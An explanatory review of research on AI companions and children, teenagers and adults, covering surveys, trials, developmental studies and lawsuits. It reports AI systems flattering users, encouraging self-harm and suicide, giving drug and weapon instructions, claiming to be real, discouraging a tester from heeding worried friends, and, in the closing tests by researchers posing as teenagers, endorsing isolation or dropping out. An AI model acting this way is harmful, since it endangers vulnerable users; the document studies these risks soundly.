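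The machines did less well at getting children to lead the conversation. In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Different but complementary* (2024), a researcher who runs such studies argues that the parts of a conversation a child leads help her thinking and social development most, and that AI still doesn't encourage them enough. A child who asks why the bear in a story is sad, and then starts talking about her own grandmother, is practising leading a conversation, which a comprehension test doesn't measure.

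For the AI companion debate, the matching test scores are good evidence that a machine can teach a four-year-old the contents of a story, but they don't show whether it can replace the practice of talking to people or whether it harms that practice.

### What children think the machine is

Young children do not seem to mistake talking machines for people. According to the Joan Ganz Cooney Center essay, children as young as four recognise that AI does not look, talk or act like a human. They also sense that it hasn't had experiences like theirs and can't truly empathise with them. The essay suggests this is why they talk to it differently.

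Other research seems to suggest the opposite. *Language Development in the Digital Age*, an editorial on earlier studies, describes children who said things to robots that went beyond what one might say to an automated system, and who often attributed emotions to them. It also reports that children readily treat human-like robots as social companions. These robots had bodies and sometimes faces, which may encourage such beliefs more than a smart speaker does.

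The two sets of findings are compatible if children put these machines in a category of their own. A four-year-old can know that a robot isn't a person, think it gets sad, and want to play with it again tomorrow. *Artificial intelligence interaction is not equivalent to social interaction* (Çeri and Yılmaz, 2026) cites research on primary-school children that fits this reading. The children did not fully equate AI agents with human partners, and how they engaged with them varied with development and context. So asking whether children "know it's not real" is a poor test of whether they could become attached to it, since even adults cry at films they know are fictional.

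In one experiment described in the editorial, children aged three to five met two robots that told them about unfamiliar animals. The children asked both robots questions and remembered their answers, but they paid more attention to the robot whose non-verbal behaviour responded more closely to their own, and were more receptive to it. This may be a sensible way to decide which people to trust, since an adult who is attending to a child is more likely to be telling her something useful. But a language model can respond promptly and relevantly while being wrong, so its responsiveness is a bad guide to its accuracy.

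None of this research traces how these beliefs change from year to year between ages three and eleven, or compares the children with adults who use the same machine, so it is hard to say at what age a child understands enough to use one safely. A child who can hold a conversation with a machine does not necessarily understand enough. The Digital Wellness Lab's *AI in Early Childhood* quotes an industry professional who said that five-year-olds find it easy to talk to the machine but hard to understand that the voice belongs to a fictional, generated character.

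### Toys, and the warnings about them

AI toys for young children were on the market by July 2025, when the Digital Wellness Lab brought together 15 American experts in child development, product design and online safety. That year the toy maker Mattel agreed with OpenAI to develop "age-appropriate" AI toys, and Elon Musk's xAI announced Baby Grok, a chatbot for children of about six. In *Policy guardrails needed as babies around the world begin to interact*, Roche, Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues (2025) expected AI "friends" for toddlers to follow.

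Unlike the machines in the reading experiments, a toy of this kind has no adult experimenter beside it and no story to finish, and a child may talk to it every day for months. Its designers have little guidance on how that might affect the child. The Digital Wellness Lab analysed more than 30 policy and advocacy documents on AI and children and found that about 66% of the coverage dealt with privacy, safety and other ethical matters, and about 5% with relationships with AI characters. Most of the recommendations treated everyone from birth to 17 as one group. The experts at the workshop disagreed even about whether presenting an AI as a friendly non-human character helps young children or creates new confusion.

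To learn how talking toys affect children, researchers would have to watch children use them at home and record what the toys replace, which could be a bedtime story with a parent or an hour of playing alone. Laboratory studies that compare a machine with an adult don't measure this.

Developmental scientists have issued warnings without waiting for such data. Roche and colleagues make the strongest case for concern. They argue that babies learn from the slightly irregular timing of real people, and that young children need partners who get tired and annoyed, because dealing with difficult emotions is how children learn to regulate their own. A toddler used to a machine that never shows annoyance might then struggle with less predictable two-year-olds in childcare. Each step is plausible, and decades of research with human partners support the claim about timing. But nobody has shown that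 toddlers who use these machines struggle with other children as a result, and Roche and colleagues write repeatedly that "we simply do not know" how these exchanges will affect children.

Some of their supporting claims also go further than the evidence. They suggest that a baby's brain may be unable to tell a good imitation from a person, but the 16- and 17-month-olds in the experiments above responded differently to people and to artificial partners, though this may change with better imitations. They also cite the Romanian orphanages, but those children were far more deprived than a child whose toy talks to them for twenty minutes a day.

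Reviews can make the evidence look more extensive than it is. Çeri and Yılmaz propose that as media become more interactive, they offer more mental stimulation but fewer chances for real social development. They acknowledge that, because research on AI before age five is limited, they borrow from studies of preteens at an outdoor camp, primary-school children and autistic children of various ages. Their firmest number comes from a meta-analysis of 38 studies of ordinary screens, which found that more screen use went with lower language scores, with a correlation of −0.14. That accounts for about 2% of the variation between children and doesn't show which caused which. The finding also can't be applied to machines that answer children, because one of the main suspected problems with television is that it doesn't answer them.

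*The Future of Child Development in the AI Era* (Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty, 2024), an earlier expert report, cites the orphanage studies and Hartshorne's estimate for grammar to support its concern about sensitive periods. Neither involves AI, so they are reasons to study how AI affects young children, but they don't show how large the effects are or even whether AI helps or harms them.

### How long researchers have followed the children

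No study described here followed infants or preschoolers long enough to detect a lasting effect of socially interactive AI. Kuhl and colleagues tested infants 2 to 12 days after the last session, and most of the experiments with animated characters and story readers measured learning immediately. In September 2025, Roche and colleagues wrote that today's infants would pass through several sensitive periods before the first research on babies and AI was complete.

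To show a sensitive period, a long follow-up study would also have to compare children who had the same amount of exposure at different ages. For example, researchers could give some families an AI toy when their child was two, give others the same toy when their child was five, and give a third group no toy. Both toy groups would keep the toy for six months and use it a similar amount. The researchers could then test every child's friendships and language three years after the toy was gone, and again at age ten.

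## How do AI companions affect teenagers, and are adults affected less?

Many teenagers already use AI companions on their own phones. Researchers know a good deal about how many teenagers use them and what they talk about, but much less about how the companions affect them. The strongest studies of effects were done on adults. These studies took AI away from randomly chosen people or followed the same people for a year.

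### How many teenagers use them?

Estimates of how many young people use AI companions range from about a fifth to nearly three-quarters, largely because surveys ask about different things. The highest estimate comes from a 2025 survey of Americans aged 13 to 17 by Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children's online safety. Spark and Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* reports that 72% of them had used an AI companion at least once, and 52% used one at least several times a month.

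That survey used "companion" broadly. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 72% includes teenagers who used a general chatbot such as ChatGPT as a simulated companion, for role-play, casual chat, social practice or talking about their feelings. The psychologist Jacqueline Nesi has suggested that the figures may still be slightly too high, because some teenagers may have counted every chatbot they had used.

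Gallup surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and published the results in November 2026. It found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Gallup treated these as separate uses, so a girl who asks ChatGPT for advice about a fight with her best friend might count only as seeking advice in Gallup's survey but as a companion user in Common Sense Media's.

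Other surveys were narrower. For *Use and perceptions of Artificial Intelligence among adolescents in Bradford, England*, Yap, Orben and colleagues (2026) asked 1,443 pupils at three schools how often they used generative AI "for social reasons". RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a nationally representative survey of 1,009 people about mental health advice. Researchers at the University of Ottawa asked 39,761 Ontario students about emotional use of AI.

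| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | US, ages 13–17 | Using any chatbot as a companion | 72% ever |
| Gallup, 2026 | 16 countries, ages 15–22 | Using AI as a companion, separately from advice | 33% |
| Yap and colleagues, 2024–25 | Bradford, ages 12–15 | Using generative AI for social reasons | 21% at least once a year, 5% daily |
| RAND, 2025 | US, ages 12–21 | Asking a chatbot for mental health advice | Nearly 20% |
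| uOttawa, 2025–26 | Ontario, grades 4–12 | Seeking help with feelings or relationships | 21% |

The Bradford pupils were mostly of Pakistani heritage and from very deprived areas, so their answers may not be typical of England. But together, answers to the narrower questions suggest that between a fifth and a third of young people use AI for company or emotional support.

Most of them have human friends too. In the Gallup survey, about 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. In the Common Sense Media survey, 80% of companion users spent more time with real friends than with AI companions. CBS News reported that 31% of the teenagers in that survey found talking to AI companions at least as satisfying as talking to friends, but Spark and Stitch Institute reports a similar figure for only a subgroup of users.

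### What teenagers type

Teenagers may not remember or admit how they use a chatbot. Maheux and colleagues avoided this problem by analysing what 3,363 American children typed into AI apps on devices where their parents had installed Aura, a monitoring app. They grouped each child's messages by app and day, then sorted the groups by theme, and a group could have several themes.

Of 42,355 such days, 62% involved using AI as a tool, such as for homework. Violence and sexual role-play each appeared on 15% of days, romantic role-play on 8%, and friend-like conversation on 6%. Tool use was more common among older adolescents, while violence and sexual or romantic role-play were relatively more common among younger users. This makes it harder to compare the effects of equal chatbot time across ages, because an hour may be mostly role-play for a 12-year-old and mostly homework for a 17-year-old.

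The median child in this study had AI use recorded on four days. One child used it on 247 days, so a few heavy users can account for many of the days in these percentages. The keystroke data also leave out the chatbots' replies. Parents who install a monitoring app may be more worried about their children than other parents, and some of the researchers work for Aura, which sells the app.

### Comfort and attachment

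Teenagers themselves describe both benefits and harms from AI companions. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,489 posts about young people's AI companions from two Reddit forums for teenagers with 139 from forums for parents.

| Theme | Teenagers' posts | Parents' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
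| Sexual content as a risk | 6% | 47% |

Berkane and colleagues think parents mention what they can notice. A sexual conversation stands out when a parent reads the log, and parents can see hours of late-night use without reading it, but a conversation about a fight with a friend looks ordinary. If they are right, a public debate that relies on parents' accounts will give too much weight to sexual content and too little to emotional support.

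Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, looked specifically for overreliance. They drew 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had judged likely to be by someone aged 13 to 17. The posters described comfort, recognition and a chance to rehearse difficult conversations, but also giving up time with people, falling behind at school and finding it hard to stop. They felt guilt or grief over the companion even though they knew it was artificial.

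These posts can't show how common dependence is, because the search favoured posts that mentioned it. Nobody verified the writers' ages either. For *The adaptive ecological trap*, Gong and Li (2026) interviewed 38 Chinese secondary school pupils, also selected for dependence. They describe a cycle that begins when a pupil reasonably turns to AI to meet a real need, such as having someone to talk to. The pupil then relies on AI so much that their ability to cope without it weakens, which increases the original need. This account is plausible, but the study didn't include pupils who used AI heavily without becoming dependent, so it can't show how often the cycle starts or what prevents it.

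### Does a warmer chatbot appeal more?

*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) tested the effect of affectionate language, a typical feature of AI companions. In the study, 284 American children aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, read two short conversations in which a student complains to a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project.

In the relational version, the chatbot expressed feelings and promised loyalty ("I've got your back no matter what happens"). In the transparent version, it was still supportive, but its tone was more informational and it reminded the student that AI doesn't experience feelings. Both versions encouraged the student to talk to the group. The children then rated each chatbot from 1 to 5.

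| Rating | Relational | Transparent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likeability | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |

The difference in closeness is about 0.6 standard deviations, which is large for a change of wording in a conversation of under 200 words. Kim and colleagues conclude that the children found both styles similarly helpful. But the averages for helpfulness differ by more than the averages for trust, so a company might not be able to remove the affection without making the chatbot seem less useful.

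Children who preferred the relational style had worse relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the transparent style or liked both. This suggests that affectionate chatbots appeal most to children who are already struggling. But the children only read the conversations, so the experiment can't show how months of talking to such a chatbot would affect them.

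Parents were more likely than children to prefer the transparent style, but the researchers asked them which chatbot they preferred for their child. This difference doesn't show that adults are less susceptible, because a mother who wants a plain-spoken chatbot for her son might choose an affectionate one for herself.

### Does distress lead to AI use, or the reverse?

Young people who turn to AI for company or comfort tend to be worse off than those who don't. They were lonelier in Gallup's survey, and in Ontario they were more likely to have serious emotional problems, feel isolated and doubt that they mattered to others. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports on a survey of 5,500 American students aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. Students who used AI when in distress had poorer well-being and were more likely to have had suicidal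 thoughts or attempted suicide.

These surveys questioned each person only once, so they can't show whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people seek out chatbots. Both Gallup's and JED's researchers say so. Part of the link in the JED survey may also come from the question itself, since a student who is rarely distressed has few occasions to use a chatbot while distressed.

Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* and found that AI use is most strongly linked to poor mental health when people use it to meet social or emotional needs. Use for learning or finding information generally has no such link, or is linked to better mental health, so total hours with a chatbot are a poor measure of risk.

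Researchers have to follow the same teenagers over time to find out whether anxiety and depression lead to AI dependence or result from it. Nagata and colleagues describe a study in China that did this. Anxious and depressed adolescents were more likely to become dependent on AI later, partly because they used it to escape their feelings and to find connection. Dependence did not predict that adolescents' mental health would later worsen.

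This is the best evidence on whether distress leads teenagers to use AI or results from it, and it suggests that distress leads to AI use more than AI use leads to distress. But it is a single study, and it could have missed an effect of AI use on distress. Anne Maheux, who led the keystroke study, told NPR that preliminary data from other researchers suggest AI use may also worsen the problems that led teenagers to it.

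Nagata and colleagues also describe two experimental findings. In one, adolescents took more risks after an animated character encouraged them to, and fewer after one discouraged them. In the other, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI, one that flatters and agrees too readily, made people more sure of themselves and less willing to accept responsibility in a conflict with someone else. The second finding supports the idea that altered input can change how people treat each other, at least briefly. Neither finding shows that teenagers are more easily influenced than adults.

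The early signs of schizophrenia and related disorders often appear in adolescence or early adulthood, so the age of greatest risk may span the usual legal boundary of 18. In a survey of 1,003 young adults that Nagata and colleagues describe, those at elevated risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of using AI intensively. It is again unknown whether intensive use raises the risk or people at risk are drawn to intensive use. If chatbots do worsen psychotic symptoms, the danger would vary with age but continue past 18.

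### What can simulated teenagers show?

Researchers can also test companions without involving children. In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used software to simulate a user who talks to an AI companion every day for 30 days. Their system writes a scene for each day, updates the user's psychological state, and scores the companion's behaviour from 0 (least safe) to 4 (safest). They tested six language models with simulated users from four age groups and at three levels of psychological vulnerability.

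| Age of simulated user | Average safety score |
|---|---|
| 3–6 | about 2.91 |
| 7–13 | about 3.17 |
| 14–18 | about 3.17 |
| 19–29 | about 2.64 |

The companions scored lowest with young adults, whom an age limit of 18 would not cover, but the scores are not directly comparable because each age group had its own six criteria. The criteria for 14- to 18-year-olds included how the companion handled a crisis. Those for 19- to 29-year-olds included whether it encouraged independence and whether it helped users connect with other people, and companions scored lowest of all on these two. They might have scored just as low on them with a simulated 15-year-old.

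The researchers also calculated, for each day, the share of trials in which the companion's average score so far was at least as good as on day one. Over the month this share averaged 51% for adolescents and 54% to 56% for the other groups, and for adolescents it kept falling late in the month. The gap is small, but it suggests that a short safety test may miss some problems that appear in a long relationship with a teenage user.

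A simulation like this can show how a companion behaves over hundreds of messages, and a company could run one before releasing a product. It can't show whether that behaviour would hurt a real teenager, because the simulated user's reactions come from the designers' assumptions and the language model's training. If the designers assume that adolescents are especially sensitive to approval, the simulated adolescents will be, even though a real 15-year-old might get bored and close the app.

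### Adults who gave up AI for two weeks

The best evidence that chatbots affect people's social lives comes from an experiment with adults who mostly used them for work. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages from other devices.

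| Outcome | Effect of giving up AI for two weeks, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10† |
| Loneliness two weeks afterwards | −0.16† |
| In-person interactions | +0.18† |
| Social support | +0.10† |
| Emotional state | No significant effect |
| Broader psychological well-being | No significant effect |

† Statistically significant at the 5% level.

An effect of −0.10 would move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The reported p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about twice the estimate. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.3, and the effects they found were much smaller.

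The random assignment shows the direction of causation if the result can be trusted, but there are two main reasons for caution. Participants knew which group they were in, so those who agreed to give up AI for a fortnight may have expected to feel more sociable and answered accordingly. More of the control group also dropped out (26%, compared with 14% of those who gave up AI), though Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they reanalysed the data to allow for this.

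The study is about general assistants. Most participants (84%) used AI most often for productivity, and only 3% of the collected conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. Giving up AI seems to have reduced loneliness partly because people turned to each other instead, with some asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. Using an ordinary assistant had displaced contact with other people, and a limit on AI companions alone would not prevent that.

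If the displacement explanation is right, loneliness should have fallen more among people who used AI for more hours a day, because they had more time to win back. It fell no more for them than for lighter users, but it did fall more among people with older ChatGPT accounts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so going without it changes more of their day.

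The reduction in loneliness two weeks later doesn't establish the kind of lasting effect that defines a sensitive period. Participants who had given up AI reported still using it less than the control group at that point, although usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference.

### Adults who turn to AI for company

Research on companionship itself relies on following adults without assigning them to anything. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. The answer to their question depended on how they measured loneliness:

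- On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier.
- On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

Folk and Dunn suggest that loneliness may lead people to use chatbots, which may then make them lonelier. They urge caution because the analyses were exploratory. The finding that chatbots increase loneliness also comes from the weaker of the two measures, a single question, which is noisier than a full scale.

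*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a more worrying result for users of a dedicated companion app. The researchers surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use of the app for companionship predicted lower well-being, and less contact with people accounted for the link. The 63% who did not return may have differed from those who did, although the researchers applied a statistical correction for this. The app may also not be the cause, since a user who moved to a new city and lost touch with friends might have become unhappier and talked to the app more for that reason.

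Some findings in adults are more favourable. Kim and colleagues cite research in which adults said that conversations with relational chatbots made them less lonely because they felt heard. This doesn't contradict the longer studies, since talking to a chatbot can make someone feel better that evening and still leave them with fewer friends after a year if it replaces enough time with people.

The only randomised evidence here on loneliness is about general assistants, and the year-long evidence on companions can't rule out other causes. None of it suggests that adults are unaffected. There is more evidence that chatbots make adults lonelier than that they harm teenagers' mental health, probably because researchers have studied adults more.

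### Why comparing ages takes so many people

To show that the risk differs by age, researchers have to compare the effects of AI companions on teenagers and adults. The existing studies used different products and measured different outcomes, so their results can't be compared directly. None of the studies described here gave teenagers and adults the same product for the same amount of time and compared the results. For social media, Orben and colleagues could at least compare estimates for each age from 10 to 20 within one survey.

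Such a study would have to be large. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to use an AI companion or not, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. If d is the effect in standard deviations, they need about

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the effect. For an effect of 0.20 in teenagers, the formula gives 392 people per group, or 784 in total, not many more than in the trial by Zhao and colleagues.

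Now suppose the effect in adults is 0.10, and researchers want to show that the effect in teenagers is larger. They need four groups, teenagers with and without the companion and adults with and without it. The quantity of interest is the difference between the two effects, which is also 0.10. Its estimate contains the sampling error of all four groups, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4:

people per group = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.10² = 3,136

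With four groups, the total is about 12,500 people, or 16 times as many as the trial in teenagers alone.

If separate trials found an effect in teenagers but not in adults, that would be weak evidence that adults are safer, because a trial with 784 adults would miss a true effect of 0.10 about 70% of the time.

Researchers can reduce the number by measuring everyone's loneliness beforehand and adjusting for it. If loneliness scores before and after have a correlation of 0.7, they need about 6,400 people instead of 12,500. Only 784 people across the four groups would be enough to detect a larger age difference, such as an effect of 0.50 in teenagers and 0.10 in adults. Nobody has run even this smaller comparison, so the lack of evidence for an age difference doesn't mean the difference is small.

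Recruiting 12,500 people would be difficult for a university laboratory, but not for a company with millions of users. Taking AI away for two weeks, as Zhao and colleagues did, would also be easier to justify with teenagers than giving them a companion that might harm them. It would be cheaper to start with existing surveys. Gallup's and RAND's samples both include people under and over 18, so researchers could check whether the link between AI use and poor mental health is stronger among the younger respondents, though any such link would still be only a correlation.

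A trial of this kind could not measure rare acute harms, such as the deaths that have led to lawsuits. Even among 12,500 people, probably none would occur in a few weeks.

### Lonely and anxious teenagers

An average effect can hide benefits to some teenagers and harms to others. Lonely or anxious teenagers may gain the most from a companion, since they have the fewest alternatives. Teenagers' posts on Reddit mention emotional support as a benefit more often than dependence as a risk. The posts also describe using companions to rehearse conversations the teenagers are afraid to have, which could lead to more contact with people.

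Gong and Li cite a meta-analysis of trials in which AI chatbots reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety in adolescents and young adults by 0.35 standard deviations. That is more than three times the size of the effect on loneliness in the deactivation experiment, though the outcomes are different. However, Nagata and colleagues warn that therapeutic chatbots, which typically have clinical oversight, differ substantially from the consumer products that teenagers use for company. A good result from a therapeutic chatbot doesn't show that an app designed to keep people talking would also help.

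Displacement may also work differently for isolated teenagers. The adults who gave up ChatGPT became less lonely partly by turning to family, friends and colleagues. A 14-year-old who gave up a companion and had nobody to turn to might just lose a source of comfort. But such a teenager might also be the most likely to stop looking for friends once a companion is always available. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the children who preferred the affectionate chatbot were those with poorer relationships.

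None of the studies described here randomly assigned lonely teenagers to use or give up an AI companion, so it is unclear whether companions help or harm them on balance. Lonely teenagers may also lack a trusted adult outside the family. In Gallup's survey, this was the characteristic that stood out most among young people who had none of the kinds of friendship covered, online or in person.

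## What other age differences could justify an age limit?

Nobody has compared how AI companions affect teenagers and adults, but researchers have compared the two groups in other ways that are relevant to an age limit. Supporters of a limit often conflate the claim that a chatbot can hurt a minor more easily than an adult with the claim that the injury changes how the minor develops afterwards. Only the second claim depends on the existence of a sensitive period.

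Suppose a chatbot tells a 14-year-old and a 30-year-old to stop taking their medication, and the 14-year-old is more likely to do it. She stops, becomes ill, then starts taking it again and recovers fully. Her later development is normal, but the chatbot still posed a greater risk to her than to the adult because of her age.

### Reasoning matures before self-control

The psychologist Laurence Steinberg has argued that people can reason like adults some years before they can restrain themselves like adults. Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues tested this on 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries, including China, Kenya, Sweden and the United States (*Adolescents’ Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, 2019).

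The researchers measured cognitive capacity, which underlies logical thinking, with tests of memory and verbal fluency. They measured psychosocial maturity, the ability to restrain oneself in emotional, exciting or risky situations, with a questionnaire about resisting peer influence and several computer tasks. In one task, participants chose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later.

Icenogle and colleagues found that cognitive capacity rose steeply until about 16 and changed little after that, while psychosocial maturity was still rising after 18. The pattern for cognitive capacity was similar in every country except Jordan. The pattern for psychosocial maturity varied more. It levelled off in the twenties in the United States, and there was no significant age trend in Jordan or Kenya.

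They propose two legal ages. The lower one, perhaps 16, would apply to decisions that people can make without time pressure, strong emotion or coercion. The higher one, 18 or older, would apply to decisions where these pressures may impair judgement.

Someone who wants an age limit on AI companions can reasonably argue for the higher age, because a 15-year-old who opens an app at midnight after a row with her boyfriend is not deliberating calmly. But psychosocial maturity rose in a straight line across the whole sample, with no step at 18, so the same evidence could support a limit of 21. The participants also did the tasks one-on-one with research staff, without friends around or anything to upset them. The driving simulator experiment that Blakemore describes is better evidence about behaviour under social pressure, because friends were present.

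Later research found that executive function keeps developing until somewhat after 16, even in calm conditions. *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) combined four American datasets covering 10,766 people aged 8 to 35. The datasets included 17 tasks, such as looking away from a light that suddenly appears. Performance improved quickly between 10 and 15 and slightly between 15 and 18, then settled at adult levels between 18 and 20, earlier than the 25 that some theories suggest. Very few of the 23 measures changed detectably after 18.

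The organisation of these skills may also change in mid-adolescence. *Developmental Changes in the Structure of Executive Function* followed Chinese adolescents aged 10 to 18 and found that two of the skills, stopping an impulse and switching between tasks, were distinct until about 15 and then merged. This doesn't show that 16-year-olds are safer with a chatbot than 14-year-olds.

Good scores on laboratory tasks don't guarantee adult judgement either. In testimony to the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2024), the psychologist Elizabeth Cauffman described a study of hypothetical decisions in which adolescents as old as 18 were less likely than adults (average age 23) to mention long-term consequences or weigh both risks and benefits. The participants were calm when they considered these decisions, so adult reasoning about unfamiliar choices may develop later than 16.

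None of these studies involved chatbots. Someone who finds it harder to resist friends or wait for a reward may plausibly also find it harder to resist a companion or close the app, but researchers would have to test that with people of different ages.

### Agreeing to data collection

Signing up for a companion app is closer to the calm decisions for which Icenogle and colleagues suggest an age limit of 16. But users disclose most of their personal information later, in conversations that feel private. Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions* reports that 24% of teenage companion users had shared personal information, such as their real name, location or secrets. The terms of service often give the company permanent rights to what users write.

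A 13-year-old who tells a companion about her parents' divorce can't easily judge what it will mean for a company to still have that conversation when she is 25. Megan Garcia (2025), who sued a companion company over her son's death, told the US Senate that chatbots' memory captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids". *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes a proposed class action that a mother and her two children brought in October 2026 over OpenAI's acquisition of children's data. The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

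Children's limited capacity to consent is a good reason to require a parent's agreement, or to forbid companies from keeping and selling what children tell them, but a weaker reason to forbid the conversation itself. If an app deleted everything at the end of each session, this objection would mostly disappear, but the other objections would remain.

### When mental disorders begin

People who are developing a mental disorder may be especially vulnerable to a chatbot that agrees with everything they write. An age limit would have more support if disorders usually began in adolescence. *Integrated Mental Health Services for the Developmental Period (0 to 25 Years)* repeats an often-quoted estimate that half of all mental disorders start by age 14 and three-quarters by age 24.

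More recent estimates of the age of onset are higher. Solmi, Radua and colleagues (2021), in *Age at onset of mental disorders worldwide*, combined 192 studies covering 708,561 people with a diagnosis. They found that 34.6% of people had their first disorder before 14, 48.4% before 18 and 62.5% before 25. The most common age of onset was 14.5.

The age bands in these figures differ in length, so it helps to divide each band's share of cases by the number of years it covers.

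| Type of disorder | Cases beginning per year of age, under 14 | Ages 14–17 | Ages 18–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mental disorder | 2.5% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Anxiety and fear-related | 2.7% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Eating | 1.1% | 8.1% | 4.9% |
| Substance use and addiction | 0.2% | 3.1% | 4.8% |
| Psychotic | 0.2% | 2.3% | 5.1% |
| Mood, including depression | 0.2% | 2.3% | 3.3% |

The yearly rate of new cases of mental disorders as a whole is highest at ages 14 to 17, and the rate for eating disorders is far higher at those ages than at 18 to 24. A companion that encourages a 15-year-old to skip meals would reach her at about the worst age. But psychotic and mood disorders, which are more relevant to chatbots that reinforce delusions or hopelessness, begin more often at 18 to 24. Only 12.3% of people with a psychotic disorder and 11.5% of those with a mood disorder first had it before 18.

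Most of the studies asked people on a single occasion to recall when their problems had started. People may forget or misdate early episodes, so the true ages could be younger. More importantly, the age at which a disorder usually starts doesn't show how much a chatbot raises the chance of developing it. These figures support more care with users from about 14 to the mid-twenties, rather than an age limit of 18.

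### Deaths, lawsuits and what courts have decided

Several young people have died after confiding in chatbots, and their families have sued. Whether a chatbot caused any of the deaths is disputed. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, reviewed court records up to 25 October 2026 and concluded that no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

In the best-known case, Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, in October 2024. She also sued the company's two founders, as well as Google and its parent company, Alphabet. She alleged that the app had caused her 14-year-old son's suicide. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that free speech protected the app's output and that product liability law didn't apply to it.

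In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed, including the wrongful death claim. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that she dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage. She also held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in its design, such as the alleged lack of age verification, rather than the ideas expressed in it.

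A judge who refuses to dismiss a case decides only that the allegations deserve a hearing. The parties in this case settled before trial, and Garcia permanently withdrew the suit in October 2026. According to Moen, three other families' suits against the company also ended in settlements that month. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. Its announcement cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

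Newer cases concern general chatbots as well as companion apps. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents families, announced a suit accusing OpenAI of negligence that led to the death of a 15-year-old. Punjabi Jagran's *13 ਸਾਲਾ ਬੱਚੀ ਨੇ Gemini AI ਤੋਂ ਮੰਗੀ ਮਦਦ* (2026) reports that in November a family accused Google's Gemini of worsening a 13-year-old girl's mental state and encouraging her to kill herself. These are allegations. An age limit that covered only companion apps would not have kept either child from using the chatbot.

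Adults have brought similar claims. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder, who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

Even if every allegation were true, the lawsuits could not show that teenagers face a greater risk than adults. To compare the risks, researchers would need the number of deaths and users at each age, and an estimate of how many of those users would have died anyway. A child's death may also attract more lawyers and reporters than an adult's. The cases give companies a strong reason to stop their products from encouraging suicide, but that reason applies to users of every age.

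### Researchers posing as teenagers

Testers at Common Sense Media, posing as teenagers, easily obtained sexual content and role-play from AI companions, even with Character.AI's protections for teenagers switched on. The companions also encouraged self-harm, gave instructions for obtaining drugs and weapons, and often claimed to be real. One companion discouraged a tester from listening to friends who were worried about how much time the tester spent with it.

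The psychiatrist Andrew Clark posed as a troubled teenager on ten leading products, including ChatGPT, companions and therapy chatbots, and proposed some of the worst ideas he could think of. Children and Screens, an American nonprofit, summarises the results:

| The invented teenager's idea | Chatbots that supported it |
|---|---|
| Staying in a bedroom for a month without human contact, while depressed | 9 of 10 |
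| Dropping out of high school | 4 of 10 |
| Dating an older teacher | 3 of 10 |
| "Crossing into eternity" with AI friends | 3 of 10 |

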